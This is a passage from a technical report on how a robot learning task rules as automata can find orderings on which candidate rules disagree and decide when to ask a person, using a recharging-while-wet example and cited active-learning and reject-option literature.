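Blue-fringe wouldn't help the robot, because "wet" can merge only with the start. Domain knowledge would help. Dupont and colleagues let the analyst declare a fluent, a fact that some events make true and others make false, and they forbid merges between states where its value differs. An analyst who knew in advance that being wet matters could declare that *w* makes the robot wet and *d* makes it dry. "Wet" could then not merge with the start, but "wet, then dried" still could. The robot would learn to accept *r* after any number of repetitions of *wd*, and to reject *wr*, without asking any questions.

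When QSM finishes without further objections, the user has approved only the scenarios it showed them, and each merge may have added infinitely many others. The result is certain to be right only when the sample already contains enough labels to separate every pair of states that should stay apart. For the robot, the sample would have to include a trace that distinguishes being wet from being dry.

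### Every machine up to a size limit

The remaining option is to keep all consistent machines with at most k states and ask the person about any ordering on which two of them disagree. If the person's rule needs no more than k states and the labels are correct, the rule is one of the candidates, so a verdict on which they all agree must be the person's verdict. This is the guarantee that Cohn and colleagues gave for points outside the region of uncertainty, applied to automata.

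With k = 2, the candidates are the eight minimal machines, and the guarantee fails because the person's rule isn't among them. With k = 3, the candidates include the person's rule. They represent 1,751 different rules, 486 of which reject *wr*, but for each of the 35 unlabelled short traces, at least two candidates disagree. They include a rule under which getting wet twice completes the task and another under which a third recharge cancels it. The table compares the options on those 35 traces.

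| Candidates | In dispute | Is *wr* in dispute? | Agreed | Agreed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight minimal machines | 17 | no | 18 | 3 |
| Conservative and strictest minimal machine | 8 | yes | 27 | 12 |
| Conservative and most permissive minimal machine | 23 | yes | 12 | 0 |
| All machines with at most three states | 35 | yes | 0 | 0 |

The three wrong verdicts in the top row are acceptances of *wr*, *wwr* and *dwr*, so a robot that followed them would recharge while wet. The 12 wrong verdicts in the row below are all refusals.

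The agent can check whether all 1,751 rules agree on a trace without listing them. It can label the trace acceptable, use a solver to check whether any machine with at most three states fits, and then do the same with the trace labelled unacceptable. If only one label fits, the candidates agree. For *wr* both labels fit, so the agent should ask. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) similarly turns the scheme of Cohn and colleagues into a series of ordinary learning problems. It also covers the agnostic setting, in which no candidate has to be exactly right. It requires a class of limited complexity (a bounded VC dimension), and automata with at most k states meet that condition because there are only finitely many of them.

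The size limit becomes more useful once the person has answered a question or two. If the person rejects *wr*, 486 of the 1,751 rules remain. All 486 accept *wdwdr* and every longer repetition of the pattern, so if three states are enough, the robot can act on those orderings without asking. The conservative machine would still reject those orderings. But the 486 rules still disagree on 33 of the 34 short traces that remain unlabelled.

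## How does the agent find an ordering on which two machines disagree?

Once the agent has chosen two machines, it can run both on the same events and search for the shortest trace that only one of them accepts. The search is fast and always finds a disagreement if there is one. For the robot, it finds five equally short orderings, most of them not worth asking a person about. The agent can keep only those that can occur where it works and would change its plans. That leaves *wr*, recharging straight after getting wet.

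### Running both machines at once

The standard method is the product construction. It builds a new machine whose states are pairs (p, q), where p is a state of one machine and q a state of the other. The new machine starts in the pair of start states, and each event a moves both halves of the pair:

δ((p, q), a) = (δ₁(p, a), δ₂(q, a)).

We mark a pair if exactly one of its two states accepts. A trace leads to a marked pair exactly when the two machines disagree about it, so finding a disagreement means finding a path to a marked pair. A breadth-first search finds a shortest one:

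1. Put the pair of start states in a queue, together with the empty trace.
2. Take the pair at the front of the queue. If it is marked, return its trace.
3. Otherwise, work out where each event leads. Add any pair not seen before to the back of the queue, with its trace.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the queue runs out, the machines accept exactly the same traces.

We can try this on the five-state conservative machine and the two-state machine that accepts once *r* has occurred. In the table, the two-state machine's state comes before the slash.

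| Pair | after *w* | after *d* | after *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| not done / start | not done / wet | not done / sink | done / done |
| not done / wet | not done / sink | not done / wet, then dried | done / sink |
| not done / sink | not done / sink | not done / sink | done / sink |
| done / done | done / sink | done / sink | done / sink |
| not done / wet, then dried | not done / sink | not done / sink | done / done |
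| done / sink (marked) | done / sink | done / sink | done / sink |

No single event leads from the start to the marked pair, but five traces of two events do: *rr*, *rw*, *rd*, *wr* and *dr*. A search that stops at the first hit returns only one of them, and which one depends on the order in which it tries events. For example, it returns *dr* if it tries them alphabetically and *wr* if it tries *w* first. To get all five, the agent has to record every shortest trace to the marked pair.

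All five end in the same pair, so the product can't tell the agent that *wr* is dangerous and *dr* is harmless.

The search takes little computation. *Decidability and Shortest Strings in Formal Languages* (2011) gives a running time of O(s₁s₂ + t₁t₂) for this kind of search, where s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of states and t₁ and t₂ the numbers of transitions. The search often doesn't reach every pair of states. The robot's machines have ten possible pairs, of which six are reachable. In a similar example from *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), two rules with four and three states have twelve possible pairs, and a breadth-first search builds five of them.

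The robot detects one event at a time, but a labelling function can return several at once. Ten detectable events allow 1,024 combinations. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) analyses machines that avoid listing them all by putting a condition on each transition, such as "wet and not charging". In the product, two transitions combine into one that requires both conditions, and the search has to check that some combination of events can satisfy both.

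A distinguishing trace is only one example of how two machines differ. Martens (2023), in *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete*, looked for a small automaton that explains the difference more generally. In his example, the shortest distinguishing trace repeats one event seven times, while a two-state automaton can describe a difference. A person might find such an automaton easier to judge, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete, whereas finding a shortest trace takes polynomial time.

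### How long the shortest disagreement can be

If two machines have m and n states, their product has at most mn pairs, so no pair is more than mn − 1 events from the start. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives a much lower limit for complete machines, which have a transition for every state and event. If two such machines differ, they differ on some trace of at most m + n − 2 events. Some pairs of machines need that many, so no lower limit holds in general.

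We can see why this holds by pooling the states of both machines, m + n in all, and sorting them into groups in rounds. Round 0 has two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. (If either were empty, the machines couldn't differ.) In round i, two states stay together only if they lead to the same verdict on every continuation of at most i events. Each round depends only on the groups from the round before, so once a round splits nothing, no later round will. The number of groups starts at two and can't exceed m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can split a group. If the two start states haven't separated by then, they never will. Bordais and Neider prove the same fact for a single machine with n states, where the limit is n − 2.

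The start states of the robot's two machines separate in round 2, and the limit for machines of this size is five events. An agent could therefore prove that two such machines are the same by testing all 364 traces of up to five events. But the conservative machine grows as the person labels more traces. If it had 20 states and the other machine had three, the limit would be 21 events, which allows more than ten billion traces, while the product would still have at most 60 pairs of states.

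### Orderings that can occur

The search described so far allows events to happen in any order. If the agent has a map of its surroundings, it can add its position to the search as a third component. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) searches over triples made up of an environment state and the progress of each of two candidate rules. The search follows only moves that the environment allows, so any disagreement it finds could really happen. If it finishes without finding one, the two rules are equivalent relative to that environment.

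Suppose the robot shuts down to charge, so every run ends at the first recharge. Then *rr*, *rw* and *rd* can't occur. Of the 23 disagreements with at most three events, only five remain: *wr*, *dr*, *wwr*, *dwr* and *ddr*.

In Roy and Huang's Taxi example, two rules differ only on traces that can't occur. One rule is "reach the goal", meaning that the passenger has been delivered, and the other is "pick up the passenger, then reach the goal". A trace with a delivery and no pickup would distinguish them, but the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. The search therefore finds no feasible disagreement, and the learner discards one of the rules without asking a question.

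That conclusion holds only for the environment in which the agent searched. If passengers could also walk to their destination, the two rules would disagree on some ordering. An agent that moves to a new building should therefore bring back the rules it discarded in the old one. The agent also needs an accurate map, since a robot whose map leaves out the short route through the water would dismiss *wr* as impossible.

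Adding the environment can make the shortest disagreement much longer, because the trace must be both feasible and disputed. *Length of the Shortest Word in the Intersection of Regular Languages* (2009) proves that the shortest trace accepted by both of two machines, with m and n states, can have mn − 1 events. The length can therefore grow with the product of the machines' sizes, rather than with their sum as it does without the environment. Roy and Huang stop the search after 30 actions during learning. Reaching this limit doesn't rule out a longer disagreement, although the limit never affected the final result in their experiments.

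### Rules written as formulas

Some agents store their rules as temporal-logic formulas instead of automata. These formulas use operators such as "eventually" and "until". Roy and Huang's default method compares two formulas without translating them into automata. After each event, it rewrites each formula into what the rest of the trace has to satisfy, a step known as formula progression. The breadth-first search works as before, but with pairs of rewritten formulas instead of pairs of states.

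For example, we can write the person's rule as "recharge before getting wet, or at some point dry off and then recharge before getting wet" and compare it with the looser rule "eventually recharge". After *w*, the first half of the person's rule has failed, which leaves "at some point dry off and then recharge before getting wet", and the looser rule is unchanged. The next event, *r*, satisfies the looser rule but not the remaining part of the person's rule, so *wr* distinguishes them.

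In the worst case, the number of pairs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, but the search builds only the pairs it reaches and stops at the first disagreement.

### Disagreements that would change the plan

A feasible disagreement may still concern something the agent would never do. The agent can check this by planning once under each machine. Suppose the robot wants to finish in as few steps as possible and has these routes:

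| Route | Trace | Steps | Two-state machine | Conservative machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through the water | *wr* | 4 | accepts | rejects |
| through the water, then over a mat | *wdr* | 7 | accepts | accepts |
| around the water | *r* | 9 | accepts | accepts |
| around the water and over a mat | *dr* | 11 | accepts | rejects |

The robot would plan *wr* under the two-state machine and *wdr* under the conservative machine. The machines also disagree about *dr*, but neither plan uses it, so the robot needs to ask only about *wr*. If the shortest route stayed dry, both plans would be *r* and the robot wouldn't need to ask anything.

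The following shortcut was worked out for this report and doesn't come from a published system. The person has already labelled the conservative plan's trace acceptable, so the agent doesn't need to list the disagreements. It can plan with the minimal machine, check whether the conservative machine accepts the resulting trace, and ask the person about the trace if it doesn't. After each answer, the agent learns new machines and plans again.

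The questions can still be odd. If the person rejects *wr*, the solver might next return a three-state machine under which getting wet twice completes the task. The robot's shortest plan would then be to step into the water, out, and back in, so it would have to ask about *ww*. These questions must eventually end, because only finitely many traces take fewer steps than the seven-step route the person has already approved. The shortcut can also miss good routes, since the robot never asks about an ordering that its minimal machine wrongly rejects.

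The nearest published idea is policy equivalence, from *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025). Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if the best behaviour under each is the same after every history of events that can occur there. This is stricter than the robot needs, because it includes histories the robot would never choose to produce.

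One of their examples also shows that an agent comparing behaviour can miss a difference between machines. A robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it passes through the forbidden one, it gets a small reward and then nothing more. The true machine has four states, but in both of its final states, success and failure, the best behaviour is to act at random. The learner therefore found a three-state machine that fits the behaviour equally well but doesn't distinguish success from failure. Similarly, our robot does nothing after it recharges, whether it was wet or dry. If it compared only what it would do after *wr*, it would find no difference, so it has to compare whole plans from the start.

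### Noticing a disagreement during a run

Plans can change, and a robot may slip into the water by accident, so it can run both machines as it moves and update the pair of states after each event. It has to look ahead for marked pairs instead of waiting to reach one, because every path to "done / sink" includes a recharge, and on *wr* the robot would already have recharged while wet.

*TATIC* (2026), a system for robots that work alongside people, has a monitor that looks one target ahead. At each evaluation, the planner supplies two candidates for the next target, and the monitor checks which of them the task allows given what has happened so far. If it allows both, the monitor reports an ambiguity and scores it from 0 to 1 based on the cost of each candidate. The robot can learn from this only that the next target is unclear, not how long it can safely put off a question.

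The following rule for timing the question is derived here. The agent should ask at the last point from which it can still finish in a way that both machines accept. It can find the safe situations by working backwards over triples of position and machine states:

1. Start with every triple in which both machines accept.
2. Add every triple from which some move is certain to lead to a triple already in the set.
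3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

The agent then asks before making any move that could take it out of this set.

Suppose the robot reaches a junction beyond the water, with the charger straight ahead and the mat to one side. At the junction both machines would still accept *wdr*, so the robot is in the safe set. Moving onto the charger would take it out of that set, so it asks the person while still at the junction. If the person says no or doesn't answer, the robot turns towards the mat and finishes in seven steps, the same number as if it had planned that route from the start.

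If the floor is slippery and the robot might slide from the junction onto the charger, the junction is no longer safe and the robot has to ask earlier. For *dr*, it has to ask before it reaches the mat, because the conservative machine enters its sink at *d* and can never accept afterwards. Crossing the mat does no harm, so the conservative machine's strictness makes the robot ask earlier than it needs to.

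Other systems act first and ask people afterwards. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes a robot that learned to set a dinner table from demonstrations and from people's verdicts on its own attempts. The robot keeps a set of candidate formulas and aims for an outcome whose acceptability is most uncertain. If the formulas differ on whether the plate has to go down before the bowl, for example, it places only the bowl. In the user study, participants gave a verdict only after the robot had finished. That is fine for a misplaced bowl, but a robot that learned about *wr* this way would have to recharge while wet to get a verdict.

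### Events without a name

None of these searches can find a disagreement about an event that the agent can't name. Suppose the robot sometimes drives its muddy wheels over a carpet on its way around the water. If its labelling function has no event for mud, a muddy run produces the same trace, *r*, as a clean one. The person has already labelled *r* acceptable, so the robot has nothing to ask about. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah explicitly assume that the named facts about a run are enough to decide whether it was acceptable.

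A partial remedy is to let the candidates differ in their labelling functions as well as in their transitions. Shehab and colleagues (2026) run two candidates on the same sequence of raw positions, which each candidate translates into events in its own way. If one candidate labelled the carpet as an event and the other labelled it as plain floor, the two could then disagree about a route across it. In one test on a four-by-four grid, their method identified which cells were the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone without receiving any labels, but it inferred this from an expert's behaviour rather than by asking a person for verdicts.

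Even this method can separate only situations that differ in the raw data. If the robot's sensors register its position but not the state of its wheels, the muddy run and the clean one are identical to every candidate. The robot could learn that something was missing only if the person happened to see the mud and rejected the run. It would then have *r* labelled both acceptable and unacceptable, and no machine can fit both labels.

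## Which disagreement should it ask about first?

The conservative machine and the most permissive minimal machine disagree about 23 orderings of at most three events, and few people would want to answer 23 questions. The usual rules for choosing a question favour the one whose answer will eliminate the most candidate machines, which makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. For the robot, they rank *wr*, recharging straight after getting wet, well below questions where a mistake would be harmless, such as whether the robot may recharge twice.

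### Splitting the candidates evenly

Halving means asking about the trace that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. Let V be the version space. For a trace x, let V⁺(x) be the candidates that accept it and V⁻(x) those that reject it. The agent asks about

x* = arg max over x of min(|V⁺(x)|, |V⁻(x)|).

Either answer eliminates at least as many candidates as the smaller group contains, so this choice maximizes the number certain to be eliminated. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) gives the rule in this form. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, scores each candidate's verdict h(x) as +1 or −1 and picks the x with the smallest |Σ h(x)|, which is equivalent. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) cites work on the same idea from 1974.

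Halving picks each question without planning for later ones. The best plan for a whole series of questions is a decision tree with the smallest possible depth, but Nowak notes that finding one is NP-complete, which is why people use halving, the greedy method, instead.

The eight minimal machines split on the unlabelled short traces as follows:

| Traces | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| *rw*, *rd*, *rr*, *rww*, *rdd*, *wrw*, *wrd*, *wrr*, *drw*, *drd*, *drr* | 4 | 4 |
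| *rwr*, *rdr* | 6 | 2 |
| *rwd*, *rdw*, *rrw*, *rrd* | 2 | 6 |
| *wr* and 17 others | 8 or 0 | 0 or 8 |

If the robot asks about *rw*, *rd* and *rr*, the eight machines become four, then two, then one. No method can guarantee fewer questions, because two yes-or-no answers can separate at most four machines. But eleven traces tie for the highest score, including *wrw*, whose truthful answer misleads the robot into rejecting *rw*. The robot therefore needs another reason to prefer *rw*, such as its shorter length. The trace *wr* has the lowest possible score because all eight machines accept it.

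Allowing three states puts *wr* in dispute, but doesn't bring it to the top. The hand count that gave 1,751 consistent rules with at most three states also gives the split on each trace:

| Trace | Rules that accept | Rules that reject | Person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *drr* | 901 | 850 | accept |
| *rww*, *rdd* | 847 each | 904 each | accept |
| *wrr* | 793 | 958 | reject |
| *rw*, *rd*, *rr* | 712 each | 1,039 each | accept |
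| *wr* | 1,265 | 486 | reject |
| *dr* | 1,373 | 378 | accept |

Of the 35 unlabelled short traces, *drr* ranks first and *wr* eighteenth. The robot would start by asking whether it may cross a drying mat and then recharge twice. The person would accept 14 of the 17 traces ranked above *wr*. The fourth, *wrr*, involves a wet recharge, but rejecting it wouldn't settle whether *wr* is acceptable, because some of the rules accept *wr* and then cancel the success at the second recharge.

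Counting like this is practical only for tiny problems. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* replaces the exact counts with estimates from an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many assignments make a Boolean formula true. An agent that did this for automata would need to count each rule once, even when several automata encode it. Otherwise, it would count the same rule again for each version with renamed or redundant states, which would distort the split.

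### When there are only two candidates

Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, applied halving to automata directly. Given k candidate machines, they scored a trace by

f(x) = 1 − 2 |½ − (c₁(x) + … + c_k(x)) / k|,

where cⱼ(x) is 1 if machine j accepts x and 0 otherwise. An even split scores 1 and a unanimous verdict scores 0. Their program evolved machines in two separate populations to keep them different, took the best machine from each, and then evolved a trace on which the two disagreed. In one run on an eight-state target, it found a machine that was right on all the training and test traces after 93 labels. A version that asked about random traces had not found one after 100.

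Bongard and Lipson point out that with only two machines, the score can only be 0 or 1. Every disagreement therefore scores the same. When an agent compares a conservative machine with a minimal one, all 23 disagreements score 1, so halving gives it no way to choose between *wr* and *dr*.

The agent could use the pair to find the disagreements and a larger set of machines to rank them. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents a suitable way to get the larger set. Its system has to work out which program a user wants from far too many candidates to list, so it draws a small random sample of the programs that fit the answers so far and uses a solver to find the question that splits the sample best. It draws the next sample while the user is thinking. Choosing questions at random took 38.5% more questions than this method on program-repair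 problems and 13.9% more on string manipulation.

Nobody seems to have published this combination for automata. For the robot, the only improvement would be replacing an arbitrary choice among the 23 with a ranking. If the sample represented the 1,751 rules well, *drr* would still come first and *wr* eighteenth.

### Asking where the verdict is least certain

Halving gives each candidate one vote. If the agent has a belief P(h), meaning a probability for each candidate h, it can add up the probability of the candidates that accept a trace:

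p(x) = Σ P(h), over all h that accept x.

Uncertainty sampling then asks about the trace for which |p(x) − ½| is smallest. Lewis and Gale (1994) named the method in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort news headlines into categories so rare that a random sample might contain no examples. They had a classifier estimate the probability that each headline belonged to a category, asked for labels on those nearest one half, and retrained it. This reduced the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 500. They warned that a single classifier, such as the one they used to estimate p, can underestimate the real uncertainty. A belief over many machines is less likely to do so, provided that the right machine is among them.

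Uncertainty sampling and halving choose the same trace if all candidates are equally probable. Otherwise, uncertainty sampling is a form of halving that weights each candidate by its probability. Ji and colleagues choose the question that minimises the total probability of the candidates left after the less helpful answer. For a yes-or-no question, this total is max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, and it is smallest when p is nearest one half. Maximising the expected information from a truthful answer leads to the same choice.

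A belief that favors small machines can make the robot's problem worse. If the 1,751 rules are equally probable, *wr* has a 72% chance of being acceptable. If the eight two-state machines instead share half the total probability, that chance rises to 86%, while *drr* stays at about 51%. The preference for simplicity that led the robot to accept *wr* would also make the robot less likely to ask about *wr*.

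### Teaching a robot to set a table

In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a table-setting robot that chose its attempts by uncertainty sampling. Their worked example has a fork, a bowl and a plate, and two candidate formulas. Both formulas require the robot to place the bowl and never place the fork. The stricter formula also requires it to place the plate before the bowl. The robot assigns the stricter formula a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7.

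The calculation that derives such a belief from demonstrations favours strict formulas. Each acceptable run that satisfies a formula with N separate requirements multiplies that formula's weight by 2^N, on the reasoning that a run is less likely to satisfy many requirements by accident. Here the strict formula has three requirements and the loose one has two, so each demonstration in which the plate happens to go down first doubles the odds in favour of the strict formula. Five such demonstrations would raise its probability from 30% to 93%, even if the person put the plate down first out of habit.

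Shah and colleagues converted the belief into a reward machine for planning. Each state records what remains of each formula after formula progression. A run ends when every formula has been satisfied, violated, or reduced to prohibitions that the robot hasn't broken. The reward is then the total probability of the formulas the run satisfies minus the total probability of those it doesn't. If the reward is R, the probability that the run is acceptable is (1 + R)/2.

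| Outcome | Strict formula | Loose formula | Reward | Probability acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate, then bowl, no fork | satisfied | satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| bowl alone | violated | satisfied | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 | 0.7 |
| fork placed | violated | violated | −1 | 0 |

The most uncertain end state is the one whose reward is closest to zero, so the robot should place only the bowl. To get it to do so, the method replaced the rewards with 1 for reaching the chosen end state, 0 for states on the way there, and −1 for everything else. The robot then learned a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, carried it out, and asked the person whether the result was acceptable. A yes would favour the loose formula, and a no would favour the strict one.

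They tested this in simulation on tasks with up to five places to visit and five to avoid. In each trial, they drew a true formula at random and gave the learner two demonstrations. One version of the learner then asked between one and six questions chosen by uncertainty, and a second asked about the results of random actions. A third received extra demonstrations instead, so all three learned from the same number of runs. They ran 200 trials for each number of questions.

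The learner that chose its questions came closest to the true formula, and its lead grew as the number of runs increased. The learner that saw only demonstrations became about equally confident, but often in a formula with too many requirements. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated similar demonstrations strengthened its belief in the extra requirements. A question can correct this mistake when another good demonstration can't, because the robot deliberately leaves out something it suspects may be unnecessary.

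They then had people teach a real robot tasks with five objects. Fifteen people took part in person and, because of the pandemic, another 12 took part remotely. In Task 1, the robot had to place a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order, and a knife and fork at any time. Six of the remote participants taught Task 2, which required the dinner plate and then the bowl, made the knife and fork optional, and forbade the small plate. Each participant gave two demonstrations, answered three questions, and then watched the robot do the task three times.

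The robot never set the table incorrectly in these tests. It ranked the true formula first for 14 of 21 participants on Task 1 and two of six on Task 2, so in 11 of the 27 cases it set the table correctly without identifying the rule. It could do this because it planned to satisfy as much of its belief as it could, and a table that meets an unnecessary requirement is still correctly set. The study had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so the evidence that the questions helped comes from the simulations.

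### Nearest and farthest rivals

An agent can also keep one machine as its current hypothesis h and choose which rival to compare it with. Roy and Huang measure how far apart two candidates are on a fixed set U of test traces:

d(h, g) = (number of traces in U on which h and g disagree) / |U|.

Nearest-first ordering picks the rival g with the smallest distance from h, and farthest-first picks the one with the largest. The agent then asks about a trace on which h and that rival disagree. A third ordering uses halving. For each rival, the agent finds the first short trace on which that rival and h disagree, then ranks the rivals by how evenly those traces split the whole version space.

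Near rivals are useful if the hypothesis is almost right. But the nearest rival is often the same rule written differently, which leaves nothing to ask about. Roy and Huang found that the order in which the learner compared rivals made little difference to the number of questions when it eventually compared them all, but mattered much more when it looked at only three at a time.

Suppose the robot's hypothesis is the conservative machine, its rivals are the eight minimal machines, and U contains the 40 short traces. The nearest rival is the strictest minimal machine, at a distance of 8/40, and the farthest is the most permissive, at 23/40. The person would reject three (*wr*, *wwr* and *dwr*) of the eight traces on which the hypothesis and the nearest rival disagree, and six of the 23 on which the hypothesis and the farthest disagree. Choosing the nearest rival therefore gives the robot a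 better chance of asking about a wet recharge, though most of the disputed traces are still harmless.

If the hypothesis is instead the machine that accepts once *r* has occurred, the person's own rule is 6/40 away, closer than any of the other two-state machines. With three-state rivals allowed, it would come before all seven of them. But a rule under which a third recharge cancels the first two is only 1/40 away, so the robot would ask about that sooner.

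### Harmless and dangerous questions

All these rules use numbers of candidates, probabilities or numbers of traces, none of which depends on what happens if the robot gets the answer wrong. If water were harmless and drying mats gave electric shocks, *wr* and *dr* would have the same scores.

Lewis and Gale's method uses losses when the finished classifier decides whether a headline belongs to a category, but not when choosing which headlines to ask about. Suppose that wrongly accepting a trace were nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one. The robot should then refuse any trace with less than a 90% chance of being acceptable, so a trace at 86% would be close to the threshold. Uncertainty sampling would still have the robot ask about traces near 50%.

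Researchers have found the same fault in inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot infers what a person values from the person's actions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that earlier ways of choosing questions ignored how badly the robot's plan might turn out. In their grid-world example, a rule based on uncertainty about actions chooses a position next to a blue cell for its second question, although the robot can't avoid blue cells from that side of the grid whatever it learns. Their rule instead chooses a position next to a yellow cell, because it selects places where the current plan might go badly wrong.

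*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case. In one earlier method, the learner asks for demonstrations starting where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a "jail" cell that nobody can leave, all actions are equally good, so the expert's choice stays unpredictable and the learner can keep asking about that cell forever. A robot that asks for verdicts on traces would avoid this problem, since one truthful answer removes all doubt about a trace, but it could still use up its questions on what follows a second recharge.

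The order matters less if the person will answer questions until only one rule remains. Halving then saves time, and the robot eventually reaches *wr*. Problems arise if the person stops answering early or the robot has to act before the questions are finished.

Discarding traces that can't occur helps a little. If every run ends at the first recharge, five disagreements remain, and *wr* comes first because 486 of the 1,751 rules reject it, compared with 378 for *dr*. But this is luck, because the robot would ask in the same order if the person objected to the mat and didn't mind the water.

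## When does the risk of acting outweigh the cost of a question?

An agent should ask about a doubtful ordering when asking is less bad than either alternative: performing the ordering and risking harm, or refusing it and perhaps giving up something the person would have allowed. For *wr*, recharging straight after getting wet, the robot should ask unless it is nearly certain of the answer. But a robot that relies on its smallest learned automata will be certain and won't ask, because all eight of them accept *wr*.

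### What each choice costs

The rule needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the ordering is acceptable
- L, the loss from performing the ordering if it is unacceptable
- g, the gain the robot misses by refusing the ordering if it is acceptable
- c, the cost of asking, which depends partly on whether the person has to give a verdict or make a comparison.

If the robot acts, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it refuses, its expected loss is pg. If it asks somebody who always answers correctly, it can follow the answer and lose only c. It should therefore ask when

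c < min((1 − p)L, pg).

Suppose that p = 0.9 for *wr*, with invented costs of L = 100, g = 5 and c = 1 in arbitrary units. Acting then has an expected cost of 10, compared with 4.5 for refusing and 1 for asking. With these costs, asking is best when p is between c/g = 0.2 and 1 − c/L = 0.99. The robot should refuse without asking below that range and act without asking above it.

A robot that couldn't ask should act only if p is above L/(L + g), or about 0.95. A question is most valuable at this threshold, where it saves an expected loss of about 4.8, compared with 2.5 at p = 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would instead rank the question at p = 0.5 higher, because it ranks questions by how close p is to 0.5.

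The robot has to measure g against the best ordering it already knows to be acceptable. In the earlier example, *wr* takes four steps and *wdr* takes seven, so g is the value of three steps. The route that produces *dr* takes eleven steps, which is more than *wdr* takes, so the robot loses nothing by refusing it and has no reason to ask about it, however unsure it is.

L separates dangerous questions from harmless ones. Suppose that in another building *wr*, *dr* and *drr* would each save the robot 5, and that wrongly crossing a mat or recharging twice would mean a loss of only 2. If all 1,751 consistent rules with at most three states are equally likely, the expected losses are as follows.

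| Trace | p | L | Act | Refuse | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wr* | 0.72 | 100 | 27.8 | 3.6 | 1 | ask |
| *dr* | 0.78 | 2 | 0.43 | 3.9 | 1 | act |
| *drr* | 0.51 | 2 | 0.97 | 2.6 | 1 | act |

Halving ranked *drr* first among the 35 unlabelled short traces and *wr* eighteenth. When the robot takes losses into account, *wr* is the only one of these three traces worth asking about.

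### Chow's rule and the value of information

Chow published the general form of this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for any table of losses. The classifier finds the label with the smallest expected loss, and declines to choose if even that loss exceeds the loss from declining. Applied to the robot's two possible mistakes, this gives the rule above. Chow's "reject" corresponds to asking, which is confusing because an automaton that rejects *wr* has given a verdict.

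If both mistakes have a loss of 1, under Chow's rule the classifier declines to answer whenever p is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the classifier answers "yes" if p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The robot's range is lopsided because L is twenty times g, but its decision also depends only on which side of each threshold p is on.

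*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, distinguishes two reasons for declining to predict. An item may be ambiguous, with evidence for both labels, or novel, unlike anything in the training data. Disagreement within a group of models is a sign of ambiguity. The eight minimal machines are such a group, and they agree on *wr*. The conservative machine reacts to novelty. An agent that consults only the minimal machines could therefore be most confident about orderings for which it has no evidence.

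Decision theorists reach the same rule by calculating the value of information, which is the expected loss of the best choice now minus the expected loss of the best choice after the answer. For *wr* with a reliable answer, this is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, which is more than c, so the robot should ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and apply it to language models that can ask a user for clarification. The usual alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. In one test, the model played a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a question cost of 0.01, the value-of-information rule scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. Across four kinds of task, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned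 alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

People may find it hard to put a number on c, since damage to a charger and annoyance at an interruption have no common unit. Franc and colleagues consider two ways around this. One limits the average loss on the cases the classifier decides alone, and the other sets a minimum share of cases it must decide alone. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to hand over the cases with the highest expected loss. A person could therefore tell the robot to ask at most two questions a day, and the robot would ask them where min((1 − p)L, pg) is largest. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a limit of this kind when the bottleneck is how fast people can handle the cases handed over.

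### Wrong answers and orderings that recur

Suppose that the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, at random. (Real mistakes are less random.) A robot that follows the answer will perform an unacceptable ordering with probability 0.1 × 0.1, for an expected loss of 1, and refuse an acceptable one with probability 0.9 × 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.45. Adding 1 for the question brings the total to 2.45, which is still less than the expected loss of 4.5 from refusing without asking. Asking stops being better than refusing when the person is wrong about 24% of the time.

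The closest published rule is for a robot that has just failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) sets the cost of the right repair at 1, the extra cost of a wrong one at 10 and the cost of a question at 3. The simulated person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The robot should then ask if its diagnosis has less than a 58.8% chance of being right. If a question costs 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask. The rule has only one threshold because this robot has to attempt some repair, whereas ours can refuse.

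If *wr* will come up N times, one answer serves for all of them, but a bad default does its damage every time. The condition for asking becomes

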